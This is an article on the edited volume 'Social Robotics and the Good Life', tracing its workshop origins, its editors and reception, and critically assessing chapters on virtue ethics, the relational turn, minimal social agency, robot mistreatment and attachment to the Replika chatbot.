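# "Social Robotics and the Good Life", edited by Janina Loh and Wulf Loh

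## How the book came about, what Wulf Loh contributed and how it was received

*Social Robotics and the Good Life* is a collection of nine philosophical essays about people's attachments to robots. Toni Loh and Wulf Loh edited it, and transcript Verlag, an academic press in Bielefeld, published it in November 2022 with the subtitle *The Normative Side of Forming Emotional Bonds With Robots*. Social robots are built to interact with people in everyday life, for instance to keep an old person company or to help teach a child. People can grow attached to them, as they do to animals, plants and sometimes objects, and such a bond can last whether or not it is returned. The "good life" is an old term in ethics for a life that goes well as a whole, which Aristotle called *eudaimonia* and philosophers writing in English often call "flourishing". The fourteen authors ask whether a bond with a robot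 can be part of such a life and, if it cannot, what would be wrong with the bond.

The book has three parts. Part I, "Understanding, Defining, Conceptualizing", is about what robots are and what kind of partner, if any, a robot can be. Part II, "Design, Imitation, Trust", covers the humanlike design of robots and the simulation of emotion. Part III, "Care, Love, Sex", covers particular kinds of relationship.

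The first editor, named on the title page as Janina Loh, now publishes as Toni Loh, and the author note uses the pronoun "they". When the book appeared, Toni Loh was an ethicist at Stiftung Liebenau, a foundation on Lake Constance, after five years at the University of Vienna. They have since become professor of applied ethics at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, according to the bookseller Schweitzer's listing. Wulf Loh was an assistant professor at the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) in Tübingen. He works on applied ethics, social and political philosophy and the philosophy of law, and he also supervised technology development projects.

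Citations date the book to either 2022 or 2023, but both years refer to the same edition. The imprint reads "First published in 2023". However, Schweitzer gives the publication date as 17 November 2022, a German database of library licences gives 20 November, and the Tübingen centre announced the book on 23 November in the University of Tübingen's *Neue Publikation* (2022). The PDF originally cost 48.99 euros, one cent less than the paperback, according to the publisher's sample of November 2022. The Fachinformationsdienst Philosophie, a German information service for philosophers, later paid to make the book open access, under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt the text with credit. The OAPEN library's record lists this funding under "Backlisttransformation", the conversion of a publisher's older titles. Two repositories added free copies in February and March 2024, so the book was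 open access by then.

### From the call to the contents page

By then the project was more than four years old. On 4 December 2019 the IZEW invited abstracts for a two-day workshop with the same title as the book. In the University of Tübingen's *CfA* (2019), the organisers asked whether relationships with robots are necessarily a form of manipulation, since the robot only simulates returning a person's feelings. They also asked whether such relationships damage the good life by replacing "real" ones, and what makes a relationship real.

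Manipulation and replacement are separate worries, although people often treat them as one. A robot could displace a person's friends without deceiving anyone, or manipulate someone who still has plenty of friends. The worry about replacement also depends on whether people who bond with robots end up with fewer or poorer human relationships, a factual question that philosophical argument alone cannot settle.

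The organisers suggested ten topics, including friendship, love, sex, care, trust, children, attraction to objects, and "disappointment, anger, and hate". They already planned to publish a book with transcript and asked speakers to send in finished papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words by the end of August 2020. The workshop was scheduled for 7 and 8 May 2020 but took place online on 13 and 14 May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

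The fullest account of those two days is *Emotionale Bindungen zu Robotern*, a two-page report in German published in July 2021 by one of the speakers, Niklas Ellerich-Groppe, a medical ethicist at Oldenburg. It describes a programme of nine talks. The book also has nine chapters, but they don't correspond exactly to the talks.

| Part | Chapter | Authors | Talk at the 2021 workshop? |
|---|---|---|---|
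| I | Virtues, Robots, and Good Lives | Charles Ess | Yes, the keynote |
| I | The Relational Turn | David Gunkel | No |
| I | From Tool Use to Social Interactions | Anna Strasser | No |
| I | Reflecting (on) Replika | Eva Weber-Guskar | Yes |
| II | You Can Love a Robot, But Should You Fight With it? | Jacqueline Bellon, Tom Poljanšek | No |
| II | Empathic Machines? | Cordula Brand, Leonie Bossert, Thomas Potthast | Yes |
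| III | Granny and the Sexbots | Karen Lancaster | Yes |
| III | Alice Does not Care | Imke von Maur | Yes |
| III | Emotional Embodiment in Humanoid Sex and Love Robots | Cindy Friedman, Sven Nyholm, Lily Frank | Yes |

Judging by their speakers and subjects, six talks became chapters and three did not. In one of those three, Michael Kühler argued that romantic love for a robot is an illusion, because every account of romantic love that he examined requires the beloved to be a person. He extended the argument to a lover who does not know that the beloved is a robot. Matthew Dennis argued that robots without bodies are the most likely to contribute to a good life, since they avoid the ethical problems of robot bodies and are cheaper and easier to obtain. Ellerich-Groppe, Merle Weßel and Mark Schweda discussed elder-care robots, which designers sometimes give a stereotyped age or gender so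 that people accept them more readily. They asked whether loosening those categories would serve old people better.

The replacements made the book more theoretical than the workshop programme. Half of Part I came from outside the workshop, with Gunkel and Strasser both writing about the status of robots in general. Bellon and Poljanšek write about negative emotions, a topic that was on the 2019 list but did not get its own talk at the workshop. The book also lost Kühler's paper, which argued most directly that love for a robot is impossible in principle. None of the nine chapters is mainly about children, although the publisher's description names child rearing as one of the areas where social robots will spread.

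### Wulf Loh's part

Wulf Loh organised the workshop with Toni Loh, Charles Ess and Regina Ammicht Quinn, a colleague at the Tübingen centre. Abstracts went to him and finished papers to Toni Loh, but this doesn't show who chose the contributions. He then co-edited the volume and co-wrote its introduction, but he has no chapter of his own. Both editors signed the introduction, and the Tübingen university bibliography credits it to them jointly, so its views can't be attributed to either of them alone. Bellon, Bossert, Brand and Potthast all worked at his centre, which leaves Poljanšek as the only author in Part II from elsewhere.

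Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh (2021), *Should my robot know what's best for me?*, is closer to Wulf Loh's own position on robots. The introduction cites it as "Fronemann et al. 2022", the year of its journal issue, but it appeared online a year earlier. The three authors contributed equally. They imagine a companion robot for an 82-year-old widower and hold that its designers may let it remind him of the brain training he has said he wants, and argue for it. The designers may not let it press him by acting sad or disappointed, because he cannot see how such a display influences him and it suggests feelings that the robot lacks. They advise designers to use simulated emotion sparingly, show when cameras and microphones are recording, and ask for consent one step at a time.

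### The editors' framework

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota* (forced labour). Karel Čapek first used it in his play *R.U.R.* (1921) for humanlike contraptions that serve people. Loh and Loh see this artificial slave as the guiding idea of the robotics that followed. The play already raised the question of whether robots can feel, since, as they point out, it ends with the prospect of a love affair between two robots.

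In their own definition, a robot is an electro-mechanical machine with some form of independent body, at least one processor, sensors that collect information about the world, and at least one effector, a component that turns signals into mechanical processes. Its behaviour is autonomous or at least appears so, which enables it to interact with its environment or influence it.

Condition (e) requires only the appearance of autonomy, so the editors can call something a robot without settling whether it decides anything. Conditions (a) and (d) exclude software. Weber-Guskar's chapter is about Replika, a chatbot with no body of its own and no moving parts, so its subject is not a robot by the editors' definition. This difficulty had already come up at the workshop in Dennis's talk, where some participants doubted that there could be a robot without a body, since any AI has to run on something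 material. The editors do not resolve it. Weber-Guskar's chapter is in the book because chatbots raise much the same questions about attachment as robots do, which suggests that the body matters less to those questions than the definition implies.

The editors classify a robot as social by where it works and how close it comes to people. Industrial robots took over jobs that people called "dull, dangerous, and dirty". Social robots work in therapy and care, in education, and even in friendship, love and sex, where the typical activities involve physical and emotional closeness. The editors' examples include Paul, which guides customers around an electronics store, care robots, the entertainment robot Pepper and sex robots. Such machines need social skills "in some form", depending on the task. Fronemann and colleagues quote a much stronger requirement from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal,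 that a social robot should be able to understand both us and itself in social terms. A shop guide would hardly meet that standard. The editors' looser usage has the advantage of leaving open the disputed question of whether robots form relationships or only "allegedly" do so.

They then sort the existing literature on robot ethics into three strands. In one, authors ask whether robots can be moral agents, beings that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. The answer depends on what one thinks moral action requires. Proposed requirements include freedom, judgement, consciousness and the ability to communicate, and some authors add empathy and emotion. Loh and Loh place Strasser's chapter in this strand, although her subject is the minimal conditions for being a *social* agent, a partner in joint action. A being might meet those conditions without being responsible for anything.

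Other authors ask whether robots are moral patients, beings whose treatment matters morally for their own sake. A robot might be a moral patient without being an agent, as many people think animals are. The editors group debates about exploiting or "enslaving" robots, their use in therapy, and robot rights under this heading. They compare the legal scholar Kate Darling's case for such rights with Kant's argument against cruelty to animals. Kant held that such cruelty corrupts our attitudes, and Darling that people who must treat robots decently are more likely to stay virtuous towards others. Neither argument implies that animals or robots are moral patients. If kicking a robot dog is wrong because of what it does to the kicker, the dog's treatment matters for the sake of people, so one can accept Darling's reasoning and still believe that robots are mere things.

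Philosophers who take what Loh and Loh call "inclusive" approaches reject the division into agents and patients. They object to the underlying picture of the human being as the main moral agent and the measure by which everyone else gains or loses standing. The book's example is Gunkel's "relational turn", in which moral standing depends on how beings relate to one another.

This scheme organises less of the book than its place in the introduction suggests. The editors use it for three chapters, those by Strasser, Weber-Guskar and Gunkel. They introduce Ess's chapter before the scheme, through virtue ethics, which concerns the traits and abilities a person needs to live well. Parts II and III are organised differently. The scheme fits the book poorly because all three strands concern the robot's moral standing, whereas the title is about the person's life. A robot with no moral standing might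 still be good or bad for someone who loves it. The editors come close to saying this when they remark that people can have emotional relationships with robots that are merely moral patients.

The editors use anthropomorphism to move from the robot's standing to its design. The word means both attributing human qualities to something that is not human and designing a thing to invite this. The editors explain that designers of social robots do the latter because people will not accept a cold or frightening machine in their private space, and they also mention the charge that such design deceives people. Loh and Loh add their own argument that the more human we judge a being to be, the more we identify with it and the readier we are to grant it a moral value like ours, and that to some extent we must do so to be consistent. The psychological claim is plausible, but the appeal to consistency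 is weaker because it applies only to people who believe that the robot resembles them in the respects that matter. Someone who smiles back at a robot but is convinced that it feels nothing can deny it moral value without contradicting themselves.

### Reception

As of December 2026, no full-length review of the book in English or German has come to light, though a specialist journal may have published a notice. The repository SSOAR labels the volume "reviewed" without naming a reviewer, but the label refers to how the text was vetted, not to a book review.

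Ellerich-Groppe's report is therefore the closest thing to an outside judgement, though he had spoken at the workshop himself. He wrote it sixteen months before the book came out and could not discuss the three chapters that the editors added. His assessment was favourable. Anyone who discusses emotional bonds with robots, he wrote, has to make clear which robots, which emotions and which bonds they mean, and he thought the workshop had helped with all three. He also found robots a useful contrast to human relationships, because they make people spell out the standards they apply to one another and ask how often anyone meets them. The workshop discussions support this. After von Maur's talk against care robots, participants pointed out that human carers can also treat people as objects, and after Weber-Guskar's they noted that human relationships also provide only some of the benefits one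 hopes for.

OAPEN classifies the book under philosophy and ethics, SSOAR classifies it under sociology and anthropology, and the Tübingen bibliography's entry for the whole volume puts it under engineering. For citing a single chapter, the contents page is a more reliable source of authors' names than the online platform Inlibra, which credits Gunkel's chapter to thirteen other contributors and leaves Gunkel out.

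## Human flourishing and the moral standing of robots

The editors classify robot ethics by the moral standing of the robot, but a book about the good life also needs an account of what people need to live well. Charles Ess, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, gives one in the opening chapter. David Gunkel and Anna Strasser focus on robots. Gunkel asks how anything comes to matter morally, and Strasser asks when a machine stops being a tool and becomes a partner.

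### Practical wisdom and "complete sex"

Virtue ethics starts from the question of what sort of person I have to become to flourish over a whole life. According to Ess, flourishing takes abilities nobody is born with, such as patience, perseverance, empathy, trust and loving. His example is a four-year-old visiting a very old grandmother. The child has hardly any of the patience the visit needs and will acquire it only through years of practice, much as a musician learns to play difficult scores.

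The ability that matters most for robots is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the capacity to judge what is right in a particular situation. In Sophocles' play, Antigone judges that she must fulfil her duty to bury her brother, even though the ruler, Creon, has forbidden it on pain of death. Ess also uses Plato's example of a ship's pilot, who knows what his skills can and cannot achieve and corrects his mistakes. Phronesis grows with experience, including the experience of judging badly.

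Ess holds that computation cannot fully reproduce this ability. He relies on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who contrasted judgement with calculation in 1976, and on Katharina Zweig, whose 2019 book has a German title meaning "an algorithm has no sense of tact". Zweig argues that, because of how machine-learning systems work, people must make context-sensitive judgements for them. Chatbots now regularly give advice on delicate social situations, and much of it is tactful, which weakens Ess's position as a claim about what machines can produce. But Ess also allows that engineers might approximate phronesis, and replies that the approximation would lack the autonomy on which real judgement depends. This second claim is about what a machine would need for a judgement to be its own, rather than about the limits of computation. Better chatbots do not refute it, but Ess offers little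 argument for it.

Some critics doubt that virtues explain much of what people do. They point to experiments in which whether someone helps others seems to depend more on chance features of the surroundings than on character. Ess replies that what people do cannot settle what they ought to do, since most societies once practised slavery. This does not fully answer the critics, who can grant the point and still worry that few people can acquire the virtues the theory recommends.

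Ess then applies the theory to sex with robots, using a 1975 essay by the philosopher Sara Ruddick. In Ruddick's account, "complete sex" requires both partners to be conscious in the first person, aware of themselves and of each other, and capable of moral action and reflection. Their emotions and bodily desire must be genuine. The desire must also be mutual, in that each wants the other to want their desire. This encourages the partners to regard each other as free, and therefore as equals whom they must respect. Ruddick knew that couples rarely meet all these conditions. "Good sex" requires less, because the partners may differ in how much they desire as long as each respects the other as an autonomous person.

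According to Ess, a robot fails these conditions. It has no awareness, and so no emotion or desire of its own, and without phronesis it cannot judge which gesture the other person would welcome. *Phronēsis, Love, and "Complete Sex"*, an earlier conference abstract by Ess, concluded that such a robot cannot offer its partner genuine loving. He still thinks that sex with a robot can be good sex for someone who knows and accepts these limits, for example in therapy or for people whose disabilities make it hard to find a partner. This is odd by Ruddick's standard, since even good sex requires respect for an autonomous partner. Ess sees this problem and says the case needs "an additional ethical layer".

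### Do machines lack awareness?

Ess's case against complete sex with robots depends heavily on the premise that they lack awareness, for which he gives little support. He reports as the "settled position" in AI that these technologies cannot have first-person awareness, citing a personal communication from the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord. For the lack of genuine emotion and desire he cites, among others, a 2015 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*. A machine might pass such a test without being aware, so the paper doesn't contradict Ess's premise, but citing it leaves unclear what evidence could count against that premise.

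Experts had not settled the matter as Ess presents it. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, found most authors sceptical that current robots have morally relevant feelings or intelligence. They also name researchers who take the possibility of conscious robots seriously, and note that the philosopher David Chalmers has done the same for future language models. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, go further and ask exactly why a particular AI lacks sentience. They offer no evidence that any AI is sentient, so their question does not refute Ess, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who is certain.

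A more defensible premise would be that nobody has shown the robots Ess discusses to be aware. His conclusion about complete sex would then be only probable, which matters little. The weaker premise is a bigger problem for his permissive conclusion. If a robot might be aware, a person who has sex with a machine built never to refuse might be wronging it, and accepting the machine's limits would not excuse them.

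### Slaves, care and lost skills

If robots are not aware, Ess has the opposite worry. Kant's ethics requires us to respect autonomous beings and never to use them merely as means. Because a robot has no autonomy, this ethics gives its owner little reason not to treat it as a slave. Ess connects such treatment with an old idea of mastery, of mind over body, men over women and human beings over nature.

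Ess proposes an ethics of care that extends beyond human beings. He draws on Joan Tronto, Maria Puig de la Bellacasa and Christina Mörtberg, who understand care as the practical, everyday work of maintaining and repairing the bodies, things and surroundings that people live among. Ess includes machines in this care and credits them, like everything else that exists, with a "default goodness". He therefore holds that we owe robots at least minimal respect and care, however far they are from autonomy.

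Default goodness seems too weak to explain what is wrong with playing a robot's master. Toasters have it too, and people use them purely as means while keeping them clean and in repair. Slavery is wrong because slaves have wills and lives of their own, which their masters override. If a robot has neither, playing its master must be wrong for another reason, perhaps because of what the role does to the owner or the picture of women it perpetuates. Ess reports a related objection from Rafael Capurro to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also finds value in everything that exists. Capurro feared that attributing value so widely would undermine the value and responsibility of human beings.

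Shannon Vallor's argument about care robots, which Ess adopts, does not depend on any claim about the worth of machines. For Vallor, care is the activity of personally meeting another's need, and people have to learn to do it "in the right ways, at the right times and places". Much of this is hard work that they would gladly hand to a robot. If they handed over all of it, they would lose the practice, and with it an ability they need to flourish. The argument is about complete replacement, and a daughter who leaves the lifting to a robot and sits down to talk with her father is still practising care, maybe with more patience than before. How much practice people need is an empirical question, and Ess cites no studies on it.

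### Gunkel's relational turn

Gunkel, who teaches at Northern Illinois University, would not begin with awareness or autonomy at all. People on both sides of the debate about robots' moral status, he argues, reason in the same way. He takes the pattern from the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and calls it a "moral status algorithm":

1. Any being with property P has moral status.
2. This being has P.
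3. So this being has moral status.

As it stands, the argument can only show that a being has moral standing. Anyone who wants to deny robots moral standing must also hold that P is necessary for it.

One difficulty is choosing which property gives a being moral standing, which Gunkel calls the problem of determination. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls, but in a society where only male heads of household had moral standing, this counted as disposing of property. Kant made reason the test, which excluded animals. Peter Singer replaced it with the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan preferred being the "subject-of-a-life", with wants, beliefs and a welfare that matters to oneself, but this also excludes most animals.

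A further problem is that researchers do not agree on what consciousness is. Daniel Dennett argued that nobody can make a computer that feels pain because nobody has a clear enough concept of pain. Feelings are also hard to detect, since no one can look into another mind and a robot that winces may simply be running a program for wincing. Denying that robots feel is uncertain too, because a later model might.

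Gunkel therefore reverses the order, arguing that when we meet others, we first respond to them as somebody or as something, and afterwards credit them with the properties that justify our response. He follows Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we are answerable to the "face" of another before we know what they are. As evidence he cites Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people treat computers much like other people, regardless of what they know about how the machines work. He adds that other cultures distinguish persons from things differently. In Plains Cree, certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them, and a record player is animate although a record is not.

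The experiments show how people respond to machines, but not whether they are right to. Ess's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" applies here too, although he welcomes Gunkel's work. The problem of detection doesn't force anyone to reverse the order either. Someone who cannot tell whether a lobster feels pain is unsure of its moral status and has good reason to be careful with it, but has no reason to conclude that pain is irrelevant.

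### Relativism, dehumanization and hidden properties

In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) parodies the relational argument. If whatever I feel responsible for has moral status, and I feel responsible for robots, then robots have moral status. But Müller likes nice pencils and expects everyone to treat them with care, so by the same reasoning pencils have moral status too. The argument does no better if a whole society worships pencils. Outsiders should perhaps respect its customs, but they need not conclude that pencils have moral status, just as they would not have to agree with a society that denied moral status to women with red hair. Kęstutis Mosakas argues more generally that, since Gunkel and Coeckelbergh appear to reject any objective standard, they can hardly avoid extreme relativism, on which no moral judgement is objectively true or false.

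Gunkel replies that relativism need not make every moral standard acceptable. Communities have to establish their standards together and keep renewing them. He borrows the term "pluralism" from Ess for the idea that cultures can share norms but interpret them differently. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that moral status, once a community has established it, is a social fact that does not depend on what individuals want.

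That reply answers the case of one man's pencils, but not that of the pencil-worshippers, and still less that of Odysseus, in whose world it was also a social fact that slave girls were property. Gunkel must be able to call that world unjust, because his case against the properties approach begins with its record of unjust exclusions. Pluralism could supply a standard for that judgment only if some norms hold across cultures. Ess at least offers a candidate, privacy, which is interpreted very differently in Norwegian research ethics and in traditional Thai families. Gunkel names no such norm, so his reply fails.

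If moral standing depends on relationships, a person could presumably lack it. Kathleen Richardson fears that the relational view would justify treating other people as things, and insists that we meet as persons in every encounter. Anne Gerdes worries that our relations with robots may obscure our relations with one another. Gunkel answers Richardson by citing the theologian Anne Foerst, who observes that each of us treats only a few people as persons and may care more about a sick dog than about a million deaths in a distant earthquake. He thinks admitting this is more honest than declaring that everyone counts.

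The reply may be accurate about sympathy, but people who feel little for the victims of an earthquake can still believe that the victims matter. Foerst makes the same distinction in the passage Gunkel quotes, writing that the ethical stance is that we have to assign personhood to everyone, even though we don't. So the reply does not answer Richardson's objection. Gerdes's worry is partly about how people will actually behave, which philosophers have neglected. *Dangerous liaisons* similarly notes in its abstract that the effect of social AI on the moral status of human beings has received far less attention than the moral status of the machines.

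Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, asks whether relationalism abandons human chauvinism or merely puts "a new dress on it", since humans still grant moral standing. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, also calls the approach anthropocentric. Gunkel accepts that humans do the judging but denies that this is a fault, arguing that people do morality, like physics, from a human position. He is right on this point, because people can make a judgement without making it in their own favour.

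Sætra also objects that relationalism still relies on properties, because how we relate to a being depends on what it is like. This objection is harder to answer. Gunkel replies that he never meant to do without properties, but treats them as effects of the relationship that appear to us within it. This plausibly explains how people come to credit a robot with feelings, but not when they are right to do so. Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, agrees that we rarely reason from properties to treatment, yet thinks that mental properties help to determine which treatment is appropriate. If someone follows Descartes in regarding dogs as mechanisms, treats them accordingly and then learns that dogs feel pain, they have a reason to change the relationship. That reason is the pain itself, which the dogs could feel before the person knew about it.

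### Strasser's minimal social agent

Strasser also wants to drop demanding, human-centred criteria for social agency, but she does not think that treating a machine as a partner makes it one, since people treat toys that way too. In her view, a robot is a social agent only if it contributes to the interaction through abilities it really has.

Philosophers of mind usually set the standard very high. In Michael Bratman's account, people act jointly only if they share an intention, which takes common knowledge and a mastery of mental concepts. Small children do not qualify, although anyone who plays hide-and-seek with them is plainly doing something together with them. Strasser infers that there are several ways of acting jointly, and that the partners need not have the same abilities. In her minimal version, the robot must meet four conditions:

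- It perceives and processes the relevant information, represents a goal as a goal and has some means of acting. Someone else may have set the goal, and the robot need not be conscious.
- It exchanges social information, which means that it can interpret signals such as words, gestures and smiles and send back signals that people understand.
- It can anticipate to some extent what its partner will do, an ability called minimal mindreading.
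- It has a minimal sense of commitment: it recognises signs that its partner is committed and signals that it will do its own part.

Conversation is her main example, because both sides work towards understanding each other. When a person smiles and says hello, and a machine detects both and returns the greeting, the two have exchanged social information. Her example of mindreading is a robot by Gray and Breazeal that can see a person and two objects, one of them behind the person's back. The robot models the scene from its own position, converts the model to the person's position and filters out the object the person can't see. It can then predict what the person will do based on what they see.

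When Strasser wrote, such abilities were spread across separate systems and worked only in limited situations. Chatbots have since made the conversational abilities common, but commitment remains the weak point. Strasser suggests that it might be enough for the human partner to supply the commitment, but then the robot needs to do nothing to meet the condition. A child can be committed to finishing a tea party with a doll in the same way. The remaining conditions still distinguish a robot from a hammer, but they leave out the reliability that people look for in a partner.

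Meeting all four conditions would not give a robot any moral claim on us. Even if a robot had helped someone lay the table every evening for years, it would still be an open question whether that person may kick it.

### Is it wrong to kick a robot dog?

Designers at Boston Dynamics kicked their robot dog Spot to demonstrate that it could steady itself. *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) records some of the public's reactions, among them "Poor Spot!" In January 2023 a young woman on a night out in Brisbane kicked another robot dog, Stampy, in the head. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, discussed that case in Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*

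On the properties approach, whether it is wrong to kick a robot dog depends on whether the robot can suffer. Sparrow writes that today's robots feel nothing, so the kick does not wrong the robot, although it would be as wrong as kicking a real dog if robots ever became sentient. The kicker may still wrong the robot's owner, but this does not explain why it disturbs people to see owners abuse their own robots.

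Gunkel would ask how the people who encounter the robot dog relate to it. Those who said "Poor Spot!" had already responded to it as somebody, while its designers were treating it as a machine under test. Gunkel wants both groups to take responsibility for their responses, but he offers no way to decide between them. Barrow therefore objects that judging case by case gives people too little guidance on how to act.

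Ess's approach focuses on the person who kicks the robot. Someone with practical wisdom would distinguish kicking a robot to test its balance from kicking it for fun, and an ethics of maintenance and repair gives us reason not to damage anything needlessly. This verdict is sensible, but it would apply equally to kicking a bicycle.

Kate Darling, whose reasoning the editors compare with Kant's, explains why a robot dog might be different. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling 2012) describes parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet, both to protect an expensive toy and because they know the child could easily equate the robot with a cat or another child. Darling applies Kant's argument about animals to lifelike robots in general, because even well-informed adults may not fully separate the lifelike from the living. Strasser recounts how participants in one of Darling's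 studies played with a robotic dinosaur called Pleo and then refused to tie it up, strike it and "kill" it. Darling suggests that societies may one day want laws to protect such robots, though she expects legislators to struggle to define "social robot" and "mistreatment".

The refusals show that people are reluctant to hurt a robot, but not that overcoming this reluctance makes them crueller, and the evidence for that causal claim is weak. Monash Lens compares it with the highly contested claim that violent video games make players violent. Most people distinguish fantasy from reality well enough, but small children often don't, so Darling's argument supports a household rule better than it supports a law that binds adults.

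Sparrow argues that kicking a robot can express an attitude that is wrong in itself, whatever effect the kick has on the person's later behaviour. He asks the reader to imagine finding an ex laughing gleefully while using a baseball bat to beat a robot that looks like the reader. According to Nyholm et al., Sparrow does not think kindness to a robot can reflect well on a person, even though cruelty can reflect badly. If he is right, Ess is wrong to expect much moral credit from caring for machines.

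The expressive argument fits the two kicks better than the other arguments do. The designers' kick expressed little more than an interest in balance. The Brisbane kick is harder to interpret, because the Russian military reportedly uses that model and Sparrow thinks hostility to robots in shared spaces may even be a sign of a healthy democracy when others use the robots to spy on and police people.

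## Deception, simulated emotion and attachment to a chatbot

People would find it harder to kick a robot dog if engineers made it whimper, even though it probably wouldn't be in pain. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist and sociologist at MIT, calls humanlike robots a "cheating" technology and says that "simulated love is never love". As Loh and Loh explain in their introduction, she thinks that such robots deceive people into believing the robots have minds and create an illusion of relationship.

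That claim is about robots, and few of the book's contributors would dispute it for the robots of their day. A critic needs a further premise to show that someone who loves a robot is making a moral mistake, and Loh and Loh offer three. A virtue ethicist can argue that a good life depends partly on human relationships, so people go wrong when they replace these with an illusion. On a duty-based view, the mistake is neglecting what we owe other people because we are attached to a robot. A utilitarian would worry that people who believe robots can suffer will count that supposed suffering when they add up everyone's welfare.

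Only the utilitarian version requires a false belief. A man who knows that his robot is a machine can still forget to visit his mother, and making the robot's nature clearer would not help. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow do rely on deception. In Weber-Guskar's summary, they argue that people can become attached to such machines only if they wrongly believe them to be conscious, and that the attachment is bad because deception is bad. The claim that attachment requires this belief is a strong one. People grieve for characters in novels without believing that they exist, and an owner might respond to a robot in a similar way.

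Michael Kühler argued at the workshop that love for a robot is an illusion because romantic love requires a person. His argument concerns a different mistake. A lover who takes a robot for a human being has the feelings but is wrong about their object, like someone who falls in love by letter with a woman a swindler has invented. One could answer him with an account of love that does not require a person. But even if Kühler is right, he has shown only that the bond is not romantic love. It might still be good for the lover, and according to Ellerich-Groppe the participants went on to discuss the consequences of such an illusion and how to judge it.

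### Anthropomorphism as a tool

Psychologists have traditionally regarded anthropomorphism as a bias typical of small children. Loh and Loh also cite Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who instead call it "a fundamental tool" that can improve how people and robots interact. They argue that social robots blur the old categories of animate and inanimate, sentient and non-sentient. Kate Darling thinks anthropomorphism is desirable only "where it enhances the function of the technology", as it may in a care robot. Catrin Misselhorn adds that a robot must not look too human if it is to elicit empathy. Others explain this by the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when they cannot tell whether something is alive.

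The defence of anthropomorphism as a tool does not answer Turkle, because a useful impression can still be false. When a robot has a job such as reminding someone to take their pills, Darling's test gives designers a limit, since they can ask how much friendliness the job requires. The test sets no limit for a companion, whose function is attachment, so that anything that makes the user fonder of it makes it work better. One then has to ask whether the attachment is good for the user.

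### Can a relationship with Replika be good?

Eva Weber-Guskar, a philosopher at Bochum, asks this about Replika, which its makers advertise as an "AI companion". Half a million people downloaded it in April 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown. One user was Libby, a single woman in Houston who spent most of her time in a small apartment. She named her chatbot Micah and talked to it about her problems, anxieties and hopes. It helped lift her mood after she had felt depressed for a few weeks.

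Some authors, including David Levy and John Danaher, think people can have friends or partners who are robots. Many others deny it, and Weber-Guskar agrees with them as far as friendship and partnership in a demanding sense are concerned. But she rejects their further conclusion that no relationship with a chatbot can be good. She reconstructs the argument for that conclusion as follows:

1. A good affective relationship requires emotional mutuality, which means that each side has feelings for the other.
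2. An AI system has no emotions.
3. So there can be no emotional mutuality between a person and an AI system.
4. So an affective relationship with an AI system cannot be a good one.

Weber-Guskar accepts that AI systems have no emotions but denies that good relationships require mutuality. Mutuality could mean that both sides feel equally strongly, but in many good friendships and marriages they don't. It could mean that they feel the same kind of emotion, but a baby does not return its parents' kind of love. Or it could mean only that both sides feel something. She challenges this last requirement with the example of people who gain a great deal from living with a canary or a hamster, although it is debatable what such animals feel.

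The hamster example does not settle the matter, since a hamster may well feel something, and Weber-Guskar concedes that she needs a further step. She defines an individual affective relationship as a long series of interactions that draw on information the two sides have about each other and give rise to feelings such as affection. Puppets and cars don't qualify because they cannot respond, whereas Replika stores what its users tell it and adapts to them. Such a relationship is good if it also produces "relationship goods", Anca Gheaus's term for benefits that people can get only from being in relationships. This definition does not require feelings on both sides.

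She finds that Replika offers users encouragement, a place to express intimate thoughts, a chance for introspection and a sense of not being alone. Practice in talking about themselves may also help users become closer to other people. As evidence she cites Vivian Ta and colleagues, who analysed Google Play Store reviews by Replika users and surveyed other users. They found that Replika reassured people, cheered them up, gave them insight into themselves and relieved their loneliness.

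Replika gets nothing out of the relationship, but Weber-Guskar argues that a good relationship must benefit both sides only to the extent that both can benefit. The requirement is meant to rule out exploitation, and nobody can exploit a program if nothing matters to it.

This defeats the argument from mutuality, because anyone who still insists on mutuality now has to say what harm its absence does. Weber-Guskar's positive case is weaker. She holds that a relationship is good as soon as it provides relationship goods, but a controlling husband can also provide companionship and encouragement. The test should be whether the person is better off overall and over time. Gheaus defined relationship goods as coming from relationships "with other people", and Weber-Guskar omits these words when she applies the definition to Replika. She may widen the term, but then she has to show that the chatbot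 provides the same good. Introspection is a doubtful example, since a diary provides it too. The evidence from Ta and colleagues comes from users' own reports and probably underrepresents people who tried the app and stopped using it.

In her reply about exploitation, Weber-Guskar also treats the relationship as having only two parties. But Replika belongs to a company, which can profit from a user's attachment at the user's expense. She mentions the danger that someone might manipulate people through their emotional dependence but sets it aside as a separate argument. With a commercial chatbot, that danger is hard to separate from the question of exploitation.

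### Weber-Guskar's conditions

Weber-Guskar thinks Replika is good only for people who are fully aware of what it can and cannot do, and her argument leaves out people with dementia who do not fully understand what they are talking to. Users may enjoy its jokes and advice, but gratitude would be misplaced, because gratitude presupposes that the other side is morally responsible for what it does. Replika also develops only part of a person's social character. Users practise talking about themselves, but they do not practise listening, patience or compassion, and they never have to answer for what they have done.

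This last point is hard to reconcile with an advantage she claims for Replika, that it does not judge. Ellerich-Groppe reports that participants at the workshop thought human partners enrich a relationship because they can be critical.

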